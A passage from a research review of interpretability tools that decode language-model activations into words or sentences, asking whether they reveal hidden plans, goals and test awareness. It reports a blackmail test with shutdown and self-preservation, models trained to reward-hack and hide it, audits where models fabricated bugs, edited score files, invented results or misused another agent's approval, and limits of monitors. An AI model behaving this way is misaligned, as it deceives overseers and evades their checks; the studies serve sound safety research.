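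Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer got fewer than 2% wrong. The researchers then altered the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. Neel Nanda later showed that linear probes also work well when they label discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. The earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels, much like the first probes for the character count.

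Karvonen (2024) found similar codes in a model trained on chess games in text notation. Linear probes recovered the board and an estimate of the players' skill, and intervening on either changed how the model played.

### Different beliefs, same next token

A model's uncertainty can also have a shape. Suppose a process prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats these three steps forever. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle has to work out which step comes next. The observer's belief is a set of three probabilities, one for each step.

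| Digits seen so far | Belief about the next step | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three steps equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| 0, then 1 | Certainly the random digit | 50% | 0% |
| 1, then 0 | Equally likely the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 | 50% | 75% |

A decoder that perfectly predicted the next token would give the same output in all three cases, even though the beliefs differ and lead to different predictions one step later.

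Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent such beliefs distinctly. When a process has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For one such process, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers trained a small transformer on that process and found a linear map from its activations that reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which activation, a linear map no longer reproduced it.

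Another process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the decoded beliefs closely matched distances between the true ones ($R^2$ = 0.95), but not distances between the next-token predictions ($R^2$ = 0.31). The researchers had to combine activations from all layers to recover this geometry, because the last layer had lost some of the distinctions between beliefs. These results come from regression and controls, so they show that the beliefs are present in the activations, but not that the model uses them.

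*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied six ordinary open language models and added interventions. The models read sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes, most of which the researchers designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Moving the activations to a different belief shifted the models' predictions to match it, while inserting a random belief did not produce the same shift. It is still unclear whether the parts of a belief that don't affect the next letter influence later predictions.

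In the same experiment, the researchers also trained a tuned lens on the true probabilities instead of the model's output. In most cases, this lens predicted the next letter better than the model did. A vocabulary-based decoder can therefore find information that the model's output does not fully reflect, but its scores still describe only the next letter.

The J-lens also counts effects on later tokens, so it might seem better suited to such beliefs. But a state that moves through a cycle affects each later token differently. Ostrow and colleagues model this with a hidden state that travels around a ring. If it makes a quarter turn per token, its effects on four successive outputs could be

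$$(1,0)+(0,1)+(-1,0)+(0,-1)=(0,0)$$

The state affects every output, but its effects average to zero. A proposed family of lenses turns each effect back by a matching angle before averaging, so the effects add up. A researcher using such a lens has to choose which rotation speed to look for.

### Uncertainty about a number

A ranked list of tokens does not show uncertainty, even when every value has its own token. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of random numbers from a bell curve. The model has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, and after about 100 examples its predictions resembled the curve. If the curve is centred on 500, a ranked list of ideal predictions starts with 500, 499 and 501 whether the numbers typically stray from 500 by 20 or by 200. As with the entropy neurons, confidence changes without affecting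 the order.

The difference does show in the activations. Activations for different averages lie along one curved path, and those for different amounts of spread lie along another. Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes for averages from 300 to 700, which reached 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate further along the path, because the path runs in a different direction there. This is a problem for any decoder that represents a quantity by one direction.

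They also tried to move the model's estimate from 300 to 500 by pushing activations in a straight line towards those for 700. The average reached 500, but the predicted spread became much too large, because a straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve. Following the curve kept the spread closer to its original value. A swap of J-lens directions also moves an activation in a straight line, so the model may still be using a quantity that the swap fails to change cleanly.

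When the numbers in the prompt switched from around 300 to around 700, the model's predicted average adjusted quickly. Its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. During that time, a short list of numbers near 700 would show little of the remaining uncertainty.

### Maps in the brain

Some neurons also represent position collectively. A grid cell in a rat's entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, fires at many places in a room that form a triangular lattice. One cell's firing can't show which of these places the rat is in, just as the ten-number circle gives 40 and 50 the same position, but cells with differently spaced lattices can together show where the rat is.

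Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Gridlike Code*, looked for a similar code in a space of ideas. People learned to recognise drawings of birds with different neck and leg lengths. These two lengths placed each bird at a point on a two-dimensional map, so a bird that changed shape moved across the map. In the scanner, people watched a bird change shape and imagined how the change would continue.

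Although fMRI cannot record single grid cells, their lattice looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees. The combined signal should therefore rise and fall six times as the direction of movement goes through a full circle:

$$\text{signal} \propto \cos 6(\theta-\varphi)$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction of movement on the map and $\varphi$ is the orientation of the person's grid. The researchers estimated $\varphi$ from part of the data and found the predicted pattern in the rest, in regions including the entorhinal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. To find it, they had to know both dimensions of the map and that the pattern should be sixfold. A decoder trained to name the birds would not have been trained to detect that pattern. The researchers also did not alter the grid, so they could not show that people relied on it to imagine the birds.

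### Memories that appear after a flash

In the bird experiment, the code was active while people used it, but some memories may persist without sustained activity. According to the activity-silent account of working memory, the brain can hold an item in brief changes to the connections between neurons. Electrodes on the scalp cannot detect these changes directly.

Wolff and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Hidden States Underlying Working-Memory-Guided Behavior*, tested this by flashing an irrelevant image, or "ping", while people held the orientations of striped patterns in memory. The brain's response to the ping depended on what the person was remembering. A classifier could recover an orientation from this response even when it could not find it in the activity before the ping. If people had learned that they could forget a pattern, the classifier could no longer recover it from the response,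 but it could still recover a pattern they had only set aside for later. People with stronger traces in the response also tended to remember more accurately.

Barbosa and colleagues (2021) reanalysed such data and argued that the memories had been active all along. In their view, the flash made the recordings less variable, so existing activity became easier to read. A decoder's failure before the flash did not show that the memory was silent.

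A transformer has no hidden store of this kind, because its weights stay fixed while it processes text. The closest equivalent is information at earlier tokens, which the model can retrieve through attention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes this comparison and suggests that language models can rely on such retrieval far more than people can. Telling a model to forget something leaves the earlier activations in place, so the information may remain recoverable.

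A researcher could perturb and read a model by adding something to the prompt or an activation and decoding the response. The simplest ping is a question, such as the one about line length that made numbers appear in Sonnet's lists. But unlike an irrelevant flash, a question gives the model a new task, and the model may convert its count into a number word only because someone asked. A few neutral tokens would avoid this problem, though they might not prompt the model to retrieve anything.

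A stronger test would combine the question with an intervention. In the line-break example, researchers could replace the activations for 42 characters with those for 30. They could then ask the model for the line's length in one run and let it continue the text in another. If the answer fell to about 30 and the line break moved to match, the answer would reflect the same count that controls the line break. However, researchers can run this test only if they have already found the curve.

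## Which plans and goals do word lists reveal, and which are they likely to miss?

Word lists should reveal plans and goals more easily than they reveal a character count. A plan to blackmail someone, for example, involves a secret, a threat and a demand, which all have names. A word list can show that a model is representing these things before it writes anything, but it is less clear whether the list shows what the model intends to do about them.

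Safety researchers have more reason to look inside models now that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore made unspoken misalignment one of its main concerns. Lindsey adds that investigations of harmful incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

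### A rhyme and a choice

The best evidence that a word list can show a plan comes from a rhyming couplet in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night,". Just before the model began the second line, the J-lens listed "fight". The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight."

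When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was already using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it. But this plan is a single word, and the poetry test failed in the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, for reasons that are still unclear.

In another experiment, the model read a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and read that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens listed "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Both versions mentioned both strategies, so the lens was not just echoing the text.

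When the researchers swapped these directions between the two prompts, the answer changed from A to B in one and from B to A in the other. The instruction to consider repeating or switching probably helped, since a property tends to enter the J-space when a prompt asks about it.

### The blackmail test

Safety testers want to know whether a model would do something harmful if it had a motive and an opportunity. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day.

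Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens before the model had written a reply. As the model read the emails about the affair, the word lists included "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first token of "blackmail". As it read the shutdown announcement, they included "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before its reply began, they included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

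The intact model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, so these words may not reveal a plan for blackmail. They may instead describe an option that the model noticed and rejected, or just the kind of story it was reading.

The lists also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers ablated the directions of 28 related tokens, such as "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", throughout the workspace layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs.

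The method itself causes part of the drop from 71% to 3%, since a model without the J-lens direction for "fake" should be less able to write that a scenario is fake. The blackmail attempts are better evidence, because the model can refuse without using any of the 28 words. It did refuse in most of the altered runs, arguing that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation.

The paper compares the ablated model only with the intact one, so general damage from the ablation could explain some of the attempts. But in the published example, the model treats the shutdown as a real threat to its existence, which looks more like a changed belief than confusion. Suspicion of being tested therefore seems to have been one reason for the intact model's good behaviour, though not the main one.

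Word lists can also help to explain behaviour that looks suspicious. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the model searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress instead. It seemed to be suppressing bad news about its developer, but as it read the results, the J-lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which explains why it left them out but does not excuse the invented progress. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the J-lens listed "honest" and "disclosure".

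In some audits of Claude Opus 4.6, the words in the lists matched what the model did. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system kernel, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the list at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. In another task, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system that the score measured, and the lists included "manipulation" and "realistic". These are selected cases, and the paper does not report how often the same words appear in harmless coding sessions.

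### Measuring suspicion

Gurnee and colleagues also turned the suspicion of being tested into a number:

$$E = \underset{\ell}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\log p_\ell(\text{fictional}) + \log p_\ell(\text{simulation})}{2} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c}\log p_\ell(c)\right]$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the probability the J-lens assigns to a word at layer $\ell$, and $c$ runs over 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". The average covers the workspace layers.

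They compared this score with a sentence decoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had used the decoder to audit Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and found suspicions that the model had not voiced. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* quotes an example from the blackmail test: "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

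The comparison used about 94,000 points at which Opus 4.6 began a turn during automated audits. At 198 of them, the sentence decoder's output indicated unspoken suspicion. The researchers scored all 198 and a sample of 594 others. A randomly chosen point from the suspicious group scores higher than a randomly chosen point from the other group about 85% of the time.

This makes the score more useful for comparing large sets of transcripts than for flagging a single turn. Only 0.2% of all points were suspicious, so an alarm that went off at 10% of the other points would produce about 9,400 alarms there, compared with at most 198 at the suspicious points. Some of those 9,400 might be correct, because the sentence decoder can also miss things.

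Other experiments support the score. It rose when researchers pushed the activations towards "test" and fell when they pushed them towards "ordinary conversation". When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the score fell on all eleven sets of prompts, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

The score was higher on twelve of sixteen evaluations than in real coding sessions at Anthropic, but it was higher than in the company's real chats on only ten. On the other six, the model may not have suspected a test, or the two words may not have captured how it represented its suspicion.

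"Fictional" can also have innocent causes, such as a discussion of novels or role-play. It often ranked high when Sonnet 4.5 played a character such as a demon or a poet. "Disclaimer" often ranked high in these role-plays too, which suggests that the model was marking the reply as one it would not normally give.

### Goals that models acquired in training

An auditor wants to detect a model's harmful goal using ordinary prompts, before the model has acted on it. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave.

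Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues looked at the top 25 J-lens tokens at the start of this model's responses. "Reward" and "bias" appeared both when a user asked for a banana bread recipe, to which the model tends to add chocolate, and when a user asked "What is 17 times 23?".

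Most of the other words were ordinary for this position, such as "assistant" and "bot". In a baseline model without the hidden objective, neither "reward" nor "bias" appeared on any prompt. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model, so an auditor using only the logit lens would have found no sign of the objective.

But "reward" names a topic, so it would fit a model that pursues reward, one that tries to avoid exploiting reward models, or one that has merely learned a lot about them. The model had learned the supposed facts and the behaviour together, so this experiment cannot separate the two. Researchers could ablate the two directions and check whether the chocolate disappears from the recipes. They could also apply the lens to a model that has learned about the biases but does not tend to exploit them.

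The other model came from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of it on 40 coding requests:

| Version | Behaviour | Deception-related words at the start of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary | Practically none |
| After training on documents that describe how to cheat on coding tasks | Not yet trained by reinforcement learning to cheat | Already common |
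| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Cheats on many tasks and misbehaves more broadly | More common |
| After safety training | Behaves well in chats but still misbehaves on agentic coding tasks | Less common again |

One request was for a program that checks credit card numbers. The baseline's lists contained "code" and "request", while the other three versions' lists contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick".

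The words became more common after reinforcement learning and less common after safety training, which fits the idea that they reflect a disposition. But they were already common when the model had only been given documents about cheating, so at that stage they may have reflected the content of those documents instead.

The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the response to begin with "I", and weaker over the first 20 tokens of responses that the model wrote freely.

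### What the successes have in common

"Fight", "switch", "fake" and "reward" are common words that each have their own token. The researchers also knew roughly what to look for, because they had chosen a line that needed a rhyme, knew how the misbehaving models had been trained, or were using fixed lists of words about deception and testing. They also read the activations while the relevant state was active. A developer who examines a new model may not know which goal to look for or which prompts would activate it.

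In one harder test, Opus 4.6 saw a function that rewarded even numbers. When the user asked for a random odd number, the model answered 42. An automated investigator had to judge, among other things, whether the model noticed that its answer had achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. The J-lens lists contained "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", but the investigator called the evidence "weak, ambiguous".

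On the questions about this transcript, the investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens and 10.0 with a sentence decoder. The answer key came from earlier sentence-decoder findings, so the comparison favoured that method. The J-lens did about as well as the sentence decoder on four of the six transcripts, including ones about a planned rhyme and suspicion of a test. On the reward transcript, the investigator had the right word but could not tell what the model was doing with it.

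*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* is similarly mixed. The reviewer would not be surprised if the J-lens failed to help in a given investigation, but points out that basically no existing interpretability method can be relied on to help every time.

### Misbehaviour that has become routine

Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at the right width and continue a Spanish text without relying on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might also bypass it if training has reinforced the behaviour enough. They infer this from harmless tasks and give no example of misbehaviour whose words disappeared from the lists as it became routine.

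Their reward-hacking model is some evidence against the idea, because words related to deception became more common even though reinforcement learning had given it a lot of practice at cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) also reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. But a probe can respond to a signal that doesn't correspond to any word, so these results don't show that a word list would also reveal the cheating. Reward hacking also happens outside specially trained models. Goodfire describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

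Kawada and Kellis's experiments support the worry, because the state that made their Llama model use a calculator's wrong answers was outside the J-space. A word list would miss this bad habit, though the habit is not scheming.

A more direct test would follow one behaviour through a long training run and measure how often it occurs and how often related words appear. If the words became less frequent while the behaviour continued, that would be strong evidence for the worry. Four versions of one model are too few to settle the question, and the words became less frequent only after safety training, which also reduced the misbehaviour.

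### Ordered plans and scattered preferences

The binding problem also affects the order of steps in a plan. A list with "backup", "delete" and "database" fits both "Back up the database, then delete it" and "Delete the database, then back it up", but only the second plan loses the data. The effect on plans is inferred, because the planning experiments with the J-lens involved only one future word or one choice.

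The order in which words appear across layers does not solve this, even though it matched the order of the calculation in Opus 4.5's arithmetic. A model can think of future steps in a different order from the one in which it will carry them out. In the couplet, the model represented the last word of the line before the words leading up to it.

Parts of a plan may also appear at different tokens. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. With citrus fruits and an arithmetic problem, when one was in the top ten, the other was too only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. Someone who reads a single token could therefore miss part of what the model was thinking about.

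Reading the word lists throughout a task would help, because each step may appear as the model gets to it. This could be enough to reconstruct a plan afterwards, but a monitor meant to stop the plan needs to detect the later steps in advance.

A goal may also consist of many weak preferences instead of one strong one. Suppose a hundred preferences each raise the score of a different word by 0.1, and each word needs another 2 points to reach the top ten. None of these words would appear in the list, but later layers could still combine the preferences' effects, which together might determine what the model does. None of the audits tested whether language models have harmful goals of this kind, which is a conjecture.

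The closest evidence comes from the model that Gurnee and colleagues trained to state ethical principles when asked to reflect. Its better behaviour did not depend on any one word. On a test of whether it admitted to fabricating software bugs, they removed nearly all of the improvement by ablating 176 token directions together.

On another test, a system prompt contained a hidden instruction to mislead users. Training lowered the model's deception score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.38 to 0.05. When the researchers ablated 63 directions in both models, the original scored 0.48 and the trained model scored 0.23, so about three-quarters of the difference between them remained. The rest of the trained disposition may have involved other words, or the lens may be unable to detect it.

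A preference can become visible when something goes against it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then forced its reply to begin with the option it liked less. Right after that, "BUT" rose in the J-lens lists. The word shows an objection but not what the model prefers. It also didn't predict the model's behavior, since in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it liked less.

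### Unnamed schemes and unengaged goals

Researchers found that the J-lens is worse at showing concepts without a short name. They gave a model 126 prompts that each required an unspoken intermediate concept with a name one to four tokens long. The lens usually found the single-token concepts, but its success fell sharply as the names got longer, and swaps also worked less well. A reader who has seen the emails can guess "blackmail" from "black", but a less familiar concept might be impossible to recognise from its first token.

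Some schemes are too specific to have a name. In one audit, Opus 4.6 had a second AI agent approve its proposed action, then used the approval as if a person had given it. The J-lens listed "fake", "fraud" and "unsafe". These words would alert a reader, who would then need the transcript to work out what the fraud was. They seem to express the model's assessment of its action, so they might not appear if the model did not assess the action as wrong.

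A goal may also be missing from the list because the current prompt does not engage it, as with a dormant trigger. For example, on prompts unrelated to coding, the J-lens showed no sign of deception in any version of the reward-hacking model, although the last version still misbehaved on agentic coding tasks. By contrast, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the other model even on an arithmetic question. An auditor cannot know in advance whether a new model's goal will show up on unrelated prompts.

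An auditor who examines the weights doesn't need to find the right prompt. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each MLP neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base version. The fine-tuned models had backdoors or other hidden behaviours, and the neurons helped an auditor find those behaviours. They selected neurons partly by their J-lens readouts, so a vocabulary-based decoder can be useful even when a goal is absent from the activations. But the comparison requires access to both versions of the model.

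### Does new scheming have to pass through words?

The strongest reply to these worries is that the most dangerous plans may also be the easiest to read. A model that schemes in an unfamiliar situation cannot rely on routine and has to combine facts it has not combined before, such as who is watching, what they know and how they would react. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-space, this kind of flexible reasoning suffered most. If scheming depends on the same representations, its main concepts should be in a form that the model could report and the J-lens could read.

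This argument works better for the concepts in a plan than for the links between them. Dawlah and colleagues probed the J-space and found almost nothing about who did what to whom. A word list could therefore contain all the main concepts of a harmful plan and still fit a harmless one. In the blackmail test, "leverage" and "threatening" appeared in a model that never attempted blackmail.

The argument also assumes that scheming resembles the tasks in the experiments, which researchers chose because they clearly required flexible reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the J-space. Their experiments covered Claude models up to Opus 4.6, and newer models that can do more reasoning without writing it out may rely on the J-space to a different extent.

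The reply is most convincing when a model works out a harmful plan for the first time without writing anything down. A monitor that reads enough tokens and layers then has a fair chance of finding at least one suspicious word. The chance is smaller if training has repeatedly rewarded the behaviour, because the model may no longer need to work anything out.

| State | What a decoder would have to read | What a word list shows | Strength of the evidence |
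|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plan or choice | The planned word or chosen option | Often the word itself | Strong for the examples in Claude, where swaps changed behaviour, but the poetry test failed on Qwen |
| Plan with several steps | The steps, their order and what each one acts on | Some of the concepts, without a reliable order | Inferred from experiments on binding and on holding two things in mind |
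| Conditional rule | The condition, the action and the link between them | Words from either part while the rule is active, and possibly nothing while it is dormant | The missing link is an inference, while a fully dormant rule leaves nothing to decode |
| Goal | What the model is trying to bring about | A topic such as "reward", or a judgement such as "fake" | Observed in two specially trained models, without a test of whether the words' directions caused the behaviour |
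| Routine misbehaviour | Whatever triggers and controls the habit | Possibly nothing | Inferred from harmless tasks, with some evidence against it from the reward-hacking model |
| Evaluation awareness | The model's belief that the current situation is a test | Words such as "fake" and "fictional", which also appear in role-play | Fairly strong, since ablating these directions changed behaviour, but too imprecise to judge a single turn |

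## Do better lenses and sentence decoders close the gap?

Since the J-lens appeared, some researchers have tried to rank single tokens more accurately, while others have built decoders that produce phrases or sentences. A better ranking can raise a token that previously scored too low. Phrases can name a concept that has no token of its own, and sentences can also express who does what to whom. None of these methods can read a dormant state from an activation that contains no trace of it.

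### Better rankings of single tokens

Researchers compute the J-lens matrix by working backwards from the final layer, multiplying derivatives layer by layer. Errors can build up, which may be one reason the lists are so noisy in early layers. The R-lens changes only this backward calculation. *R-lens*, the forum post that introduced it, borrows three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs.

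One rule treats the divisor in each normalisation as a fixed number, and another does the same for the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function. The remaining rule applies where an MLP multiplies two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Multiplying each number by the product's derivative with respect to it gives $xy$ both times, for a total of twice the actual product, so the R-lens halves both. Halving doesn't help with effects that averaging makes too small. In the earlier example of two rare features that together raise a token's score to 1, the J-lens estimated 0.02, and halving would reduce that to 0.01.

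The change helps in early layers. On the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never shows it at that token. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appears at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. Some concepts appear only in early layers, where the J-lens misses them. On the token "Verona", for example, the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th.

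The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The researchers also ablated each lens's direction for the intermediate concept in 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, ablating the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than ablating the J-lens or logit lens direction. Some of the noise in the J-lens's early layers therefore comes from the lens itself, at least in these open models.

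Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens. In preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate concepts more reliably than either of the other two lenses.

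The result is one matrix per layer, so the limit on fixed directions that Gu and colleagues proved still applies. Suppose a direction raises the score of "yes" in one cluster and lowers it in another. Dropping one cluster stops the effects from cancelling but gives the wrong sign for activations in the dropped cluster. Better rankings also don't restore the links between words, which Dawlah and colleagues found were missing from the R-lens too.

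### What one token can say about a procedure

A single token can sometimes hint at a procedure. When Qwen 3.6 27B works out a least common multiple, the J-lens lists "gcd" (greatest common divisor), which suggests a standard method: multiplying the two numbers and dividing by their greatest common divisor. For 27 and 90, that gives 27 × 90 / 9 = 270.

*Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* describes a test of whether Qwen uses this method. The researchers replaced the model's representation of the divisor 9 with that of 3, and the answer changed to 810, which is 27 × 90 / 3. The word "gcd" had suggested the hypothesis, but its J-lens direction had no causal effect, so they tested the hypothesis with directions for the divisors that they built from sample problems.

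The researchers also pushed activations away from the Chinese tokens for "what does this mean". Qwen then answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutrition facts instead of recognizing the pun. But an automated search through many kinds of text found only a handful of other tokens that revealed something non-obvious about the model's processing. They suspect that most such operations have no single-token name, even in Qwen's vocabulary.

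### Directions for whole words and phrases

The template lens can name concepts that take several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues proposed it in an appendix to the J-lens paper. To build a template for a word $w$, researchers write passages that lead up to the word without containing it, and average the activations at the end of those passages. The template is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

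where $\mu_w$ is that average, $\mu$ is the average over the passages for all words, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance, which describes how activations vary. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. If two uncorrelated directions differ equally between $\mu_w$ and $\mu$, but one has four times the variance, it gets about a quarter of the weight.

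In the blackmail test, the J-lens listed "black", which is also a colour. A template gives "blackmail" its own direction, no matter how many tokens the model needs to write it. The benefit depends on the tokenizer, since "blackmail" is already a single token in Qwen 3.6.

In *Template lens*, the pseudonymous developer ec75hash (2026) built templates for 12 words and phrases in Qwen 3.6 27B and tested them on new passages. The table shows how often each lens found the right concept at layer 60 of 64.

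| Tokens in the name | Template lens ranks the right concept first of 12 | J-lens ranks its first token in the top ten of 248,320 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 92% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% |
| 4 | 92% | 0% |

The template lens had only 12 options, so the size of its lead means little. Its accuracy hardly fell as the names got longer, which is a more useful result. However, the lenses were applied just before the model wrote each word, which makes the test easier than finding an unspoken thought.

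The template lens did less well on a larger set of 175 words, including 62 about deception. It ranked the right word first in 31% of new passages and identified the right category, such as deception or honesty, in 65%. The templates for "scheming" and "duplicity" were among the weakest, and the one for "bluff" responded to a cliff. ec75hash warns that the templates don't yet distinguish a model that is being deceptive from one discussing deception.

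*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides a bigger set for the same model, with more than 13,000 entries, including "ice cream" and "what this means". Someone still has to choose each entry. The set could include whole statements such as "the dog bit the man", but with 100 nouns and 20 verbs, there are 100 × 99 × 20 = 198,000 statements in which one noun acts on another. A decoder that composes its own phrases doesn't need them listed in advance.

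One such decoder, the oracle lens, is a copy of the model that receives an activation in place of one token of a prompt and lists the phrases that the activation encodes. *Oracle Lens*, by agu18dec, describes a version for Qwen 3.6 27B that has produced "Statue of Liberty", as well as "Adam Smith" in a case where the model never mentioned him.

Researchers score an oracle lens by how much of the variance in whitened activations its phrases explain. Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which stops a few large directions from dominating the score. Gurnee and colleagues reported that ten short phrases from such a lens explained 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5. In the main Qwen version, eight phrases explain 18%. More training examples probably wouldn't raise that score much, because 200,000 labelled examples gave about the same result as 100,000. The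 training labels themselves explain 48%, so the lens could improve considerably, but matching them would still leave more than half of the variance unexplained.

A phrase such as "user deceives operator" could preserve who is deceiving whom, which a word list loses. But explained variance doesn't show whether an oracle lens identifies this correctly.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

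The sentence decoder used in Anthropic's audits is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. The verbalizer describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from this description alone. Training rewards the pair when the prediction is close to the original activation, so nobody has to label what the activation means.

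Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both the verbalizer and the reconstructor as copies of the model they want to study. Without preparation, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. They therefore ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read text passages and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.

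The main training then minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it, and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the descriptions can't convey its original length.

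They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\text{average}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training. These scores can't be compared with the oracle lens's because these activations are not whitened.

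On five tests where the researchers knew what information to expect, the descriptions became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 version's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

Model size may also matter. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* mentions that an NLA for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model worked surprisingly well on simple concepts but did not reproduce the results on planning in poetry.

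### What the descriptions revealed

The descriptions helped most when researchers didn't know what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. On one such prompt, descriptions of the model's activations kept suggesting that the user's first language was Russian, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found training data that fitted this explanation.

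In another case, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only where the model wrote its answer, which suggests that it noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's features also found that it had calculated the answer in advance.

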